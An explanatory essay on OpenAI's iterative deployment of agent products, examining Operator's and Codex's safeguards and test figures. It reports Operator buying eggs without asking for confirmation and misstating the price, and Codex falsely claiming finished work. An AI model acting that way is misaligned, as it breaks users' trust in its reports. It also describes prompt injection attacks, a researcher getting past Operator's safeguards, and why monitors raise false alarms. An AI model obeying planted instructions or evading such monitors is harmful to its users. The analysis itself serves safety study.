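# OpenAI's iterative deployment of agent products as a safety method

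## What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in stages of growing capability or access, and using what the developer observes at each stage to improve the safeguards of the next. OpenAI presents it as a safety method, reasoning that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a system, so the developer should release a limited version, watch it and correct it. Since January 2025 OpenAI has applied the method to agents, which can mistakenly spend a user's money or send private data to a stranger. The first, Operator, uses a web browser on its user's behalf. Codex, released in May 2025, writes and runs software, and ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combines a browser with other tools.

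### Agents, their safeguards and their paperwork

An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to complete a task over many steps. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a user asks about flights, a chatbot suggests some, whereas an agent can open the airline's site, fill in the passenger's name and pay. An agent's actions can take effect before anyone reviews them, and an error in an early step can affect all the later ones.

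Agents also read material that strangers wrote, which exposes them to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. A hotel review, for example, might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest emails. One defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, so a deceived agent can do less damage. Other defences involve the user, such as the approval requests, direct user control and supervision rules that came with Operator.

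Developers often score safeguards of this kind by recall and precision. Recall is the share of cases needing a confirmation, refusal or alarm in which the system gives one. An agent that asks permission in 90 of the 100 cases where it should has a recall of 90 per cent. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and it can be low even when recall is high if the thing to catch is rare. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 with software for detecting text written by its language model GPT-2. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s.

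When machine-written texts are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose that a machine wrote one text in a hundred, and that a detector judges 95 per cent of both human and machine-written texts correctly. Out of 10,000 texts, it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Its recall is therefore 95 per cent, but its precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, is only 16 per cent. At an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, precision rises to about 91 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for rare attacks on an agent.

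OpenAI has often introduced new products as research previews, which are early releases, often to a limited group of users, that the company says it will watch and revise. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI reports the model's safety tests and safeguards at launch. The company also has a Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating severe risks from a model and for the safeguards each rating requires. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Operator among the releases for which OpenAI had published findings under these rules.

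The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated High in one of these areas significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat and requires safeguards even during development. Most harm that a shopping or coding agent could cause falls far below either level, so the Framework covers only part of agent safety.

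In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to extending its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this change as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published later, in September 2026, announced the first model that the company rates Critical, a rating based on the model's cybersecurity abilities.

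### The doctrine of March 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives the fullest explanation of why releasing AI should make it safer. The argument depends on two views of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

OpenAI wrote that it now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the one before, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment, in the company's words, "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, developers would learn little from earlier systems and could only prepare for the jump by treating today's systems with more caution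 than their abilities seem to warrant.

The argument for iterative deployment depends on later models resembling earlier ones. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and critics doubt that the steps between systems are small enough for those lessons to carry over.

OpenAI claimed that iterative deployment improves understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and widens access to what AI can do. Outsiders can check the first claim by asking what the company learned and what it then changed. Whether society has time to adapt depends as much on the pace of releases as on their order. Any release would widen access, even a careless one, so wider access is a reason to deploy rather than evidence that deploying in stages makes a system safer.

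### From GPT-2 to the statements of 2023

OpenAI was releasing models in stages before it made iterative deployment a doctrine. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The February version had 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

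Between releases, OpenAI gathered evidence on whether to continue. Staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four universities and institutes studied the models under special agreements. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version just released, could still change its plans for the largest one, but neither did. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten, in order of size. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had cautioned that the monitoring covered public discussion, and that highly skilled groups, such as those working for states, are harder to observe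 and might have been active without being detected.

MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some AI researchers thought the exercise was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The idea spread anyway, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard options for developers. The time between stages is meant for monitoring misuse and studying harms, which generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staged release works only while the developer controls access. The same paper notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the model's files leaked 12 days later.

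In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an interface that kept the model on its own computers, so it could see how customers used the model and cut them off. With GPT-2, it had published the model files, which it could not take back. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but many of them had other aims, such as spam for dubious medical products or the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it thought long misleading articles were the main danger. A pilot with a few customers indicated that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

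OpenAI turned this experience into general policy in 2023. In February, *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise situations with only one chance to get things right. It added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the upsides and downsides shifted. In April, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made nearly the same case OpenAI makes now. It argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so OpenAI would release new systems, with substantial safeguards, to a steadily broadening group of people. Deployment was meant to supplement testing before release, and OpenAI had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it. In December, when OpenAI (2023) introduced the first Preparedness Framework, it credited its experience with iterative deployment for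 improvements in its safety procedures.

### The method as a loop

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later gave the clearest description of the method as a procedure. The company wrote it after trouble with an unreleased model that its staff were using. OpenAI said it allowed limited use under monitoring, paused access when problems emerged, built new tests and safeguards from those problems, and then restored access. In general terms, the loop has five steps.

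1. Limited release: the developer restricts who can use the system, or what it can do.
2. Monitoring: the developer watches real use closely enough to notice failures and misuse.
3. Diagnosis: it works out why a failure happened and whether existing tests should have caught it.
4. A new test or safeguard: it turns the diagnosis into something that will catch or prevent the failure next time.
5. Wider release: it gives access to more people, or lifts a restriction, because step 4 worked.

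GPT-3's release followed most of this loop. OpenAI started with a private beta, reviewed how customers used the model, and revised its misuse detection in response. It dropped the waiting list once it had, by its own account, more confidence in that detection. The first step need not involve customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats use by the company's own staff as a separate stage between research in sandboxes and release to the public.

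Learning from deployment, as used here, requires an observation from people using the system for their own purposes, and a later test, safeguard or access decision that changed because of it. The finding about output length qualifies because it came from customers' use of the model and changed OpenAI's view of which safeguards were worth having. A flaw that hired testers find before launch does not qualify, however useful the fix. Neither do Cornell's credibility scores, which came from a survey and would have been the same if OpenAI had released nothing.

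Neither a wider release nor a period without incidents necessarily shows that a company has learned from deployment. If the company fixed the date of the wider release in advance, the release shows only that nothing went wrong badly enough to stop it. A period without recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety if the company's monitoring would have missed them. Outsiders can rarely judge either point because the developer holds the usage records. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, which would help.

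### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, worked on the GPT-2 release and was first author of the 2022 account of GPT-3. He praised most of the March 2025 document but criticized its account of OpenAI's history, which used GPT-2 as the example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage argued that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that none of the caution around the release rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

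The 2019 record supports Brundage's account. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that staggering the releases allowed time for risk analysis, and that findings from the smaller models would inform decisions about the larger ones. This matches the continuous view, though they did not call it that. Brundage co-wrote the report and so has a stake in the dispute, but the report predates it by more than five years. The strongest point in favor of OpenAI's version is that much of the evidence in 2019 came from studies, and fairly little from watching people use the model. The lack of observed misuse does not settle whether the caution was excessive, because one would expect the same result if the danger was never great or if the delay gave people time to prepare.

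Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. If OpenAI attributes past caution to a mistaken theory, the next person to ask for a delay will find it harder to make the case. He thought the passage implied that people needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that a gradual rollout may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it.

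Other passages in the same document are hard to reconcile with a rule of deploying until disaster is imminent. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it seeks to develop safeguards even for dangers that are not yet causing harm. It also accepted that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might deploy it only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. But these passages describe restrictions as future measures, and do not specify how much evidence would trigger them or who would have to produce it.

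The Preparedness Framework, revised a month later, is more definite about severe risks. Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so the burden of proof is on those who want to release it. OpenAI also conceded in the framework that past deployment is mainly a guide to existing risks, and that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Most failures of agent products fall below the High threshold, where no comparable rule applies, so Brundage's worry still holds for them.

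OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment and appears never to have answered Brundage in public. Its position has since moved some way towards his. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The proposal places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, but it applies to the training of the most advanced models and does not specify what a company must show before releasing an agent to the public.

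## Operator, January 2025: a browser agent that asks before it acts

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview. Users typed a request into a chat window and could watch on screen as Operator carried it out in a web browser running on OpenAI's computers. At the launch demonstration, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it from Instacart, a delivery service, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025).

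Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, which OpenAI built on its GPT-4o chat model. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the model received a screenshot, reasoned about the next step, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It then received a new screenshot showing the effect, and continued until the task was finished or it needed the user. Because it worked from the same pixels a person sees, it could use sites that have no separate interface for software, but it could also misread a price.

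The model was unreliable by later standards. On OSWorld, a test of tasks on a full desktop computer, it succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for humans. OpenAI also tried some everyday requests ten times each. Operator built a music playlist in all ten attempts but found a townhouse that met several conditions in only three. When OpenAI reworded a search for a concert hall to include hints about which filters to use, successes rose from three to eight. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 75.0 per cent on a revised version of OSWorld, according to SiliconSnark's *Computer-Use Agents, Explained* (2026).

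Operator's first users were American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it was starting small to learn from users. It planned to extend access to the cheaper Plus plan and to the Team and Enterprise plans once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale", but did not say what would give it that confidence. The price limited the number of users and probably selected for people with more experience of AI than most, whose habits may be a poor guide to how the general public would supervise an agent.

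OpenAI widened access to Operator by country before it widened access by subscription tier. It opened Operator to Pro subscribers in Britain, India, Japan and several other countries in February 2025, and in the European Union in March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Plus and Team subscribers got access to Operator's main functions in July, when OpenAI built them into ChatGPT agent and announced that it would close the separate Operator site, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

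### How OpenAI sorted the risks

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) distinguishes tasks, which are the goals a user sets, from actions, which are the steps the model takes to reach them. OpenAI sorted both by how badly they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its example, searching for shoes changes nothing, but completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong pair, so the policy required a safeguard at that step. The same rule covered sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI barred the model from helping with some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, because it thought the risk was too high.

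Sorting actions as well as tasks matters because a harmless request can include a harmful step. For example, an agent asked to tidy an inbox may delete something the user needs.

OpenAI then divided the possible harms by source. A misaligned user might ask for something harmful, a misaligned model might make a harmful mistake, and a misaligned website might try to deceive the agent. OpenAI used "misaligned" for any party whose behaviour could cause a task to harm the user or the public, whereas researchers usually reserve the word for models whose goals differ from those their developers intended. This division shaped the safeguards. Refusals mainly address harmful users, confirmations address the model's mistakes, and the prompt injection monitor addresses hostile websites.

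OpenAI's staff first looked for weaknesses by attacking a version of Operator with no safeguards, and were told to step in before it did any real harm. The company then added protections and asked external testers in twenty countries to get around them. Because Operator was connected to the live internet, OpenAI advised the testers to avoid tasks that could hurt anyone, and some built mock websites and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise might therefore have missed the worst real-world risks, and gave this as a reason for releasing Operator to a limited group first.

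OpenAI also rated Operator under the Preparedness Framework then in force, which allowed the company to release only models rated Medium or lower. Operator's highest rating was Medium, for persuasion, a rating it inherited from GPT-4o. It received Low ratings for cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Operator was rated Low for biological threats and autonomy in large part because it made errors reading text, an accidental protection that a more accurate model would lack. It succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts at tasks that might help automate biological work. When OpenAI asked it to copy the start of a published virus genome, it found the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters each time. In the autonomy test, it got through a website for renting computing power in 60 per cent of attempts, but reading errors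 spoiled much of its work with code and passwords.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Operator's first safeguard was refusal. OpenAI trained the model to decline harmful tasks, such as ordering illegal drugs, and in the company's tests Operator refused 97 per cent of harmful requests that only an agent could carry out. Automated checks could also warn or block the user, and a blocklist kept Operator away from many gambling sites and from drug and gun retailers. OpenAI added what it called proactive refusals for tasks that are legal and usually innocent but too risky for an early agent, such as banking transactions and decisions on job applications. Operator refused 94 per cent of these tasks in a test that used artificial examples.

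Operator would accept the shoe order, as it should. It would also accept the order if the buyer were using someone else's card, because it refuses only when the request or the screen shows signs of harm. Its caution also leads it to refuse harmless requests. In one standard test, it accepted only 55 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

While Operator compares shoes, it reads reviews and advertisements by strangers. OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions in such material and added a prompt injection monitor, a separate model that checks the screen for suspected attacks. If a review contained instructions to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger, the monitor should pause the task and ask the user whether to continue. In GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a transcript of the launch broadcast, a presenter compares the monitor to antivirus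 software. Antivirus software is best at recognizing attacks that someone has seen before, and the monitor may share this limitation. Because the monitor looks for planted instructions, it is also not much help against a fraudulent shop that advertises shoes it will never send.

When a shop asked for a password or card number, Operator was supposed to stop and ask the user to operate the browser directly, which OpenAI called takeover mode. Operator took no screenshots while the user typed, so the model never saw the password, but it was up to the user to notice a fake login page. Once the user handed back control, Operator was logged in to the account and could use any payment card saved there. Logins also carried over between sessions unless the user cleared them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recommended starting a fresh session for each task and giving Operator payment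 details only at the checkout.

On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, Operator used watch mode, which required the user to keep watching and paused the agent when they became inactive or left the page. For the shoe purchase, this would matter only if the task led to such a site, for instance to find a discount code in the user's email. Watch mode could not protect users on sites OpenAI had not classed as sensitive. It also detected only whether the user was present, so someone could move the mouse now and then without reading anything.

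The last safeguard is a confirmation, in which Operator should pause just before payment and ask the user to approve the order. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained OpenAI's standing instructions for the model, and Willison published extracts. Under these instructions, Operator should seek approval before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This spares the user repeated questions, but leaves only one chance to notice an earlier mistake, such as picking the wrong size.

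When Operator asks for confirmation, the user relies on information from the same model that may have misread the page. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, described such an error in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page actually offered a plan that cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. Fowler noticed because the price seemed too low and he checked the browser window. If Operator had asked him to approve the switch, its request could have contained the wrong price.

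### Mistakes and missed confirmations

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model without these safeguards on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight within a few minutes. In the other five, which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and twice wrongly removed email labels in bulk.

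Five serious errors in 100 tasks give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The requests were also OpenAI's predictions of what people would ask for, because the product had no public users yet.

OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90 per cent. If the same reduction applied to serious errors, about one would remain in every 200 tasks. The company did not explain how it calculated the figure. It also reported that, on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the final model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it. If missed confirmations are unrelated to mistakes, confirmations at that rate can prevent at most 92 per cent of the harm, and only if users catch every mistake put in front of them. A 90 per cent reduction therefore seems to require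 users to catch nearly all of them. OpenAI published no test of how often real people notice an error when an agent asks for approval.

OpenAI reported only an average across categories of about 30 tasks each, so Operator could have been very good at asking before purchases and much worse at asking before deletions. OpenAI also gave no precision figure for confirmations. Low precision would mean that many of Operator's requests for approval were unnecessary, and that users were getting used to clicking yes.

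At a recall of 92 per cent, Operator is more likely to miss at least one confirmation when a task has several consequential actions. Suppose a user asks it to reserve a table, email the guests and move another appointment. If each confirmation has a 92 per cent chance of appearing, independently of the others, the chance that all three appear is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78 per cent, which leaves about a 22 per cent chance that Operator misses at least one. Without independence, that chance could range from 8 per cent, if Operator always missed either all three or none, to 24 per cent, if it never missed more than one.

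A missed confirmation does harm only when Operator is also making a mistake. If missed confirmations and mistakes were unrelated, five serious errors per 100 tasks and an 8 per cent chance of a missed confirmation would produce one unchecked serious error in about 250 tasks. But the same misunderstanding can cause both, as Fowler found in February 2025.

Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts, which had his credit cards on file, and told Operator it could add more eggs to check a final price. Then he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him that he had bought a dozen eggs through Instacart for $31.43, including a tip and several fees. Operator had not asked for permission, and it reported the total as $19.68. Watch mode evidently did not apply, since the task continued without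 him. Operator had treated a request to search as a request to buy. An agent that makes this mistake may also assume the user has approved the purchase, and so skip the confirmation that would have caught the mistake.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Some missed confirmations were to be expected with a recall of 92 per cent. The company had already begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The reference to ambiguity suggests that OpenAI was learning which requests led to missed confirmations, and this may be the best example of Operator's safeguards changing in response to use. But the company appears never to have published a new recall figure for this version of Operator, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes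 worked.

The purchase also exposed a weakness in the design, because OpenAI had trained the model to ask, but nothing in the checkout prevented it from paying if it didn't. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet that instead requires the user to authorize each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID.

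### Prompt injection and the monitor

OpenAI tested the model's own resistance to prompt injection separately from the monitor. It collected 31 scenarios in which some earlier version of the model had followed planted instructions. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible 62 per cent of the time. Adding only written instructions to the model lowered this to 47 per cent, and the final model's rate was 23 per cent, equivalent to about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the examples by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught and watch mode also covered.

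Every scenario came from a past failure, so the test was harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack. But OpenAI already knew about these weaknesses when it prepared the final model. The score of 23 per cent therefore measures how far OpenAI had fixed known weaknesses, and gives little evidence about attacks that nobody had yet tried.

Even a successful defence could leave the user with a difficult decision. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email addressed to Operator instructed it to take a survey. Operator paused, told the user that they had sent the email and requested the survey, and asked whether to proceed. Operator was right to pause, but if the email had come from a stranger, its question would have given the user a false reason to agree.

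The monitor did much better than the model. On 77 attempted attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to defeat a system, it had a recall of 99 per cent. It missed one borderline example, which had not worked on Operator. OpenAI also reported that it raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 per cent in a day after new discoveries in one session.

The speed of this improvement supports OpenAI's plan to update the monitor as new attacks appear, which it said it could do within hours. It also casts some doubt on the 99 per cent figure. OpenAI did not say whether it tested the updated monitor on new attacks or on those that had prompted the update. If it reused the same attacks, 79 per cent may be the better guide to how the monitor performs against new ones. The update does not count as learning from deployment, since testers prompted it before launch.

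The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 benign screens from normal operation, or about 0.34 per cent. If false alarms were independent, about 15 per cent of tasks involving 50 screens would stop unnecessarily at least once (1 − 0.9966^50), but false alarms probably cluster on certain kinds of page. Willison reproduced one that Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, had shared. The system paused while a user was making a meme because the caption, "I can assist with any user request", might conflict with the user's instructions.

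OpenAI gave the monitor's precision as 90 per cent, but precision depends on how common attacks are, as it did for the GPT-2 detectors. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack. Over 10,000 screens, the monitor would almost certainly catch the attack but would also raise about 34 false alarms, so its precision would be roughly 3 per cent. At each alarm, the user must choose between keeping the task paused and marking the screen as safe. After dozens of false alarms, many users would probably mark the real attack as safe too.

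On 12 February 2025, less than three weeks after launch, OpenAI made Operator's monitor more precise so that users would see fewer safety prompts, according to *Analyzing OpenAI Operator* (2025), an outside summary of the company's release notes. The timing suggests that real use prompted the change. A monitor can also raise fewer false alarms by becoming less sensitive, and the summary gives no precision or recall figures for the updated monitor.

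Outsiders also tested the defences. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* that he got past the safeguards soon after launch and reported this to OpenAI, and that his attack later stopped working. The release gave him the access he needed, though he was looking for flaws rather than using Operator for his own errands.

### Developers take over part of the oversight

On 11 March 2025, nearly seven weeks after Operator's launch, OpenAI offered the underlying model to selected developers through its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Those developers now shared responsibility for supervision. In Operator, OpenAI ran the browser, wrote the model's standing instructions and designed the screen on which users approved actions. Developers who used the API could change the instructions, connect the model to an entire computer and build their own products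 around it, so whether a person saw a warning in time depended partly on them.

OpenAI described how this increased the risks in an addition to the system card. The model was less familiar with environments other than browsers and would make more mistakes there. Developers who changed its instructions might find it easier to bypass its restrictions. A successful prompt injection could do more damage on a user's own computer than in a remote browser, and automated access made it possible to send more spam or commit more fraud.

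OpenAI carried over Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, which gave developers early warning of suspicious instructions. It also expanded its own monitoring for misuse and supplied a ready-made container, a kind of sandbox, in which developers could run the model. It recommended that developers isolate the model and regularly review its actions. OpenAI's developer guide discouraged trusting the model with high-stakes tasks or in "fully authenticated environments", where it has access to a user's accounts, though developers could ignore all of these recommendations.

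Before the API release, OpenAI had testers try to make the model ignore its restrictions, commit harmful mistakes outside the browser and skip confirmations. It concluded that the existing safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse by developers remained possible. It did not publish success rates for these tests, so readers cannot compare the API version with Operator's 92 per cent recall. OpenAI described the API's new safety measures as part of its iterative deployment strategy and limited who got access, but the addition presents evidence only from testing and none from Operator's first seven weeks in use. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a model based on o3 in May, it left the API version on GPT-4o.

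### What early users found, and what OpenAI published

Early users complained that Operator was slow and needed too much supervision. Futurism quoted a member of a Reddit forum for ChatGPT Pro subscribers who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it did not ask for help when it clearly needed it. Fowler called the constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations. Yash Kumar, who worked on Operator at OpenAI, told AARP, an American organization for older people, that it could do a lot of things but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

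These complaints reflect a conflict between convenience and oversight. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in practice a user would not have to watch Operator reserve a table and could do other things until it came back with a question, according to GoTranscript. That freedom is much of an agent's appeal, and it may be reasonable for a restaurant reservation, but the user's attention was also one of Operator's main safeguards. If an agent asks too rarely, it can make unwanted purchases, such as the eggs, but asking too often gives people little reason to use it or trains them to approve without reading.

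Later changes made Operator easier to supervise. Besides the February update to the monitor, *Analyzing OpenAI Operator* lists a one-click button for approving actions, added on 25 February, and a prompt asking users whether Operator had completed the task, added on 12 March. The button saves time but also makes careless approval easier. The completion prompt could have given OpenAI a lot of data on how often Operator failed in real use, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any of the answers.

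Nearly all the published numbers on Operator's safety come from before launch, including the 13 mistakes, the 92 per cent recall for confirmations, both refusal rates, and the results for prompt injection and the monitor. OpenAI could have produced similar figures from real use. According to Futurism, it could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days, even after users deleted them, and it told users that both automated systems and human reviewers looked for new threats. It could have reported how often users rejected a proposed action, for example, which would give some idea of how many mistakes confirmations stopped. The share of monitor alarms that users marked as safe would also have been informative, though users can be wrong.

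OpenAI has described one finding from Operator's use in some detail, and it concerned demand. A team member analysed users' requests and found that many combined research with action, as the developers recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. OpenAI's only public accounts of what it learned from users about safety are its statement about the eggs and a few lines in the release notes. It may have learned much more internally, but it opened Operator to more countries within a month of launch without publishing any evidence from the first month that the safeguards were working.

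## Codex, May 2025: a coding agent in an isolated environment

Operator could ask before each purchase because a shopping task has few steps that matter. But a coding agent fixing a bug may search a project's files, edit several of them, run the tests, read the errors and try again, and a long task can take hundreds of commands. Approving 200 commands at ten seconds each would take a user more than half an hour, and nearly all of them would be harmless. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Sandbox* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason to let the agent work freely within fixed limits. Codex therefore relies mainly on a sandbox and on the user's review of the finished work.

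### The launch and the container

OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), access went first to ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise customers worldwide, a wider first release than Operator's. Some OpenAI engineers were already using Codex daily, and Cisco and three other companies had tried it. OpenAI drew advice about productivity from these early testers, recommending that users give well-defined tasks to several agents at once.

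Codex ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model trained for software engineering. The user connected a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes, and typed a request. For each task, OpenAI created a container, which works like a separate computer, and copied the repository into it. During setup, the container had internet access to download other software the project needed. OpenAI cut the connection before the model started work. The model usually took between 1 and 30 minutes to finish a task.

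OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that this isolation ruled out several kinds of harm. Codex could not attack a website, send the user's code to a stranger, or delete files on the user's laptop. Operator's confirmations had depended on the model's behaviour, but a container with no internet connection blocks a request whatever the model tries to do.

The container could not make the code itself safe. Codex might write a security flaw by mistake, or instructions hidden in the repository might lead it to insert a backdoor. Either would take effect once the user accepted the code and ran it outside the container. Isolation also made Codex less useful. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a review written around the launch, judged the precautions reasonable but noted that some problems are harder to diagnose and test without the web.

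### What OpenAI tested before launch

OpenAI identified four risks specific to Codex: harmful requests, prompt injection, coding mistakes and false claims of finished work. It published scores for all except coding mistakes, but did not give the number of cases in any test.

To address harmful requests, OpenAI trained codex-1 on artificial examples of people trying to develop malicious software. The model refused 97 per cent of such requests in a large artificial test and 98 per cent in a set compiled by the company's policy experts. OpenAI also wanted the model to accept legitimate work that uses similar techniques, but did not publish how often the model mistakenly refused it. The company added two monitors to detect malware requests and other prohibited tasks in real use.

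Codex ignored 98 per cent of prompt injections in a test built for coding tasks. OpenAI gave two examples of the attacks. One told the model to abandon its task, and the other told it to end its answer with "HACKED!". These are easy to score but much milder than the harms OpenAI feared, such as leaked code and deleted data. The result is not comparable with Operator's, because Operator's test used only past failures.

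OpenAI found through early testing, rather than deployment, that Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. It built training environments with missing files and other obstacles, penalised the model when its report did not match its actions, and rewarded it for admitting what it could not do. On artificial examples, the share of cases in which Codex correctly reported failure rose from 15 to 85 per cent. In the remaining 15 per cent, a user who trusted the report could still be misled.

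OpenAI listed only the sandbox and the user's review as protections against coding mistakes. It gave no estimate of how often Codex wrote faulty or insecure code, though it had published an error count for Operator.

### Checking the work afterwards

When Codex finished a task, it presented a log of its actions and a diff, which shows the lines it had added and removed. OpenAI trained it to cite this evidence, so a claim that the tests had passed came with a link to their output. The user could ask for changes, copy the code, or turn it into a pull request, which lets colleagues review the code before adding it to the main version of the project.

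Logs are a good defence against false claims if the user reads them. They help less with subtle flaws, because code can pass its tests and still have flaws that the tests don't check for. OpenAI wrote that it was still essential for users to review all the code themselves before using it. As with Operator's confirmations, it published no data on how often users did this or how many errors they caught.

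### Optional internet access, June 2025

On 3 June 2025, 18 days after launch, OpenAI extended Codex to Plus subscribers and let users give the agent internet access while it worked, though access stayed off by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two limits users can set: a list of permitted sites, and a rule that allows only requests that fetch information.

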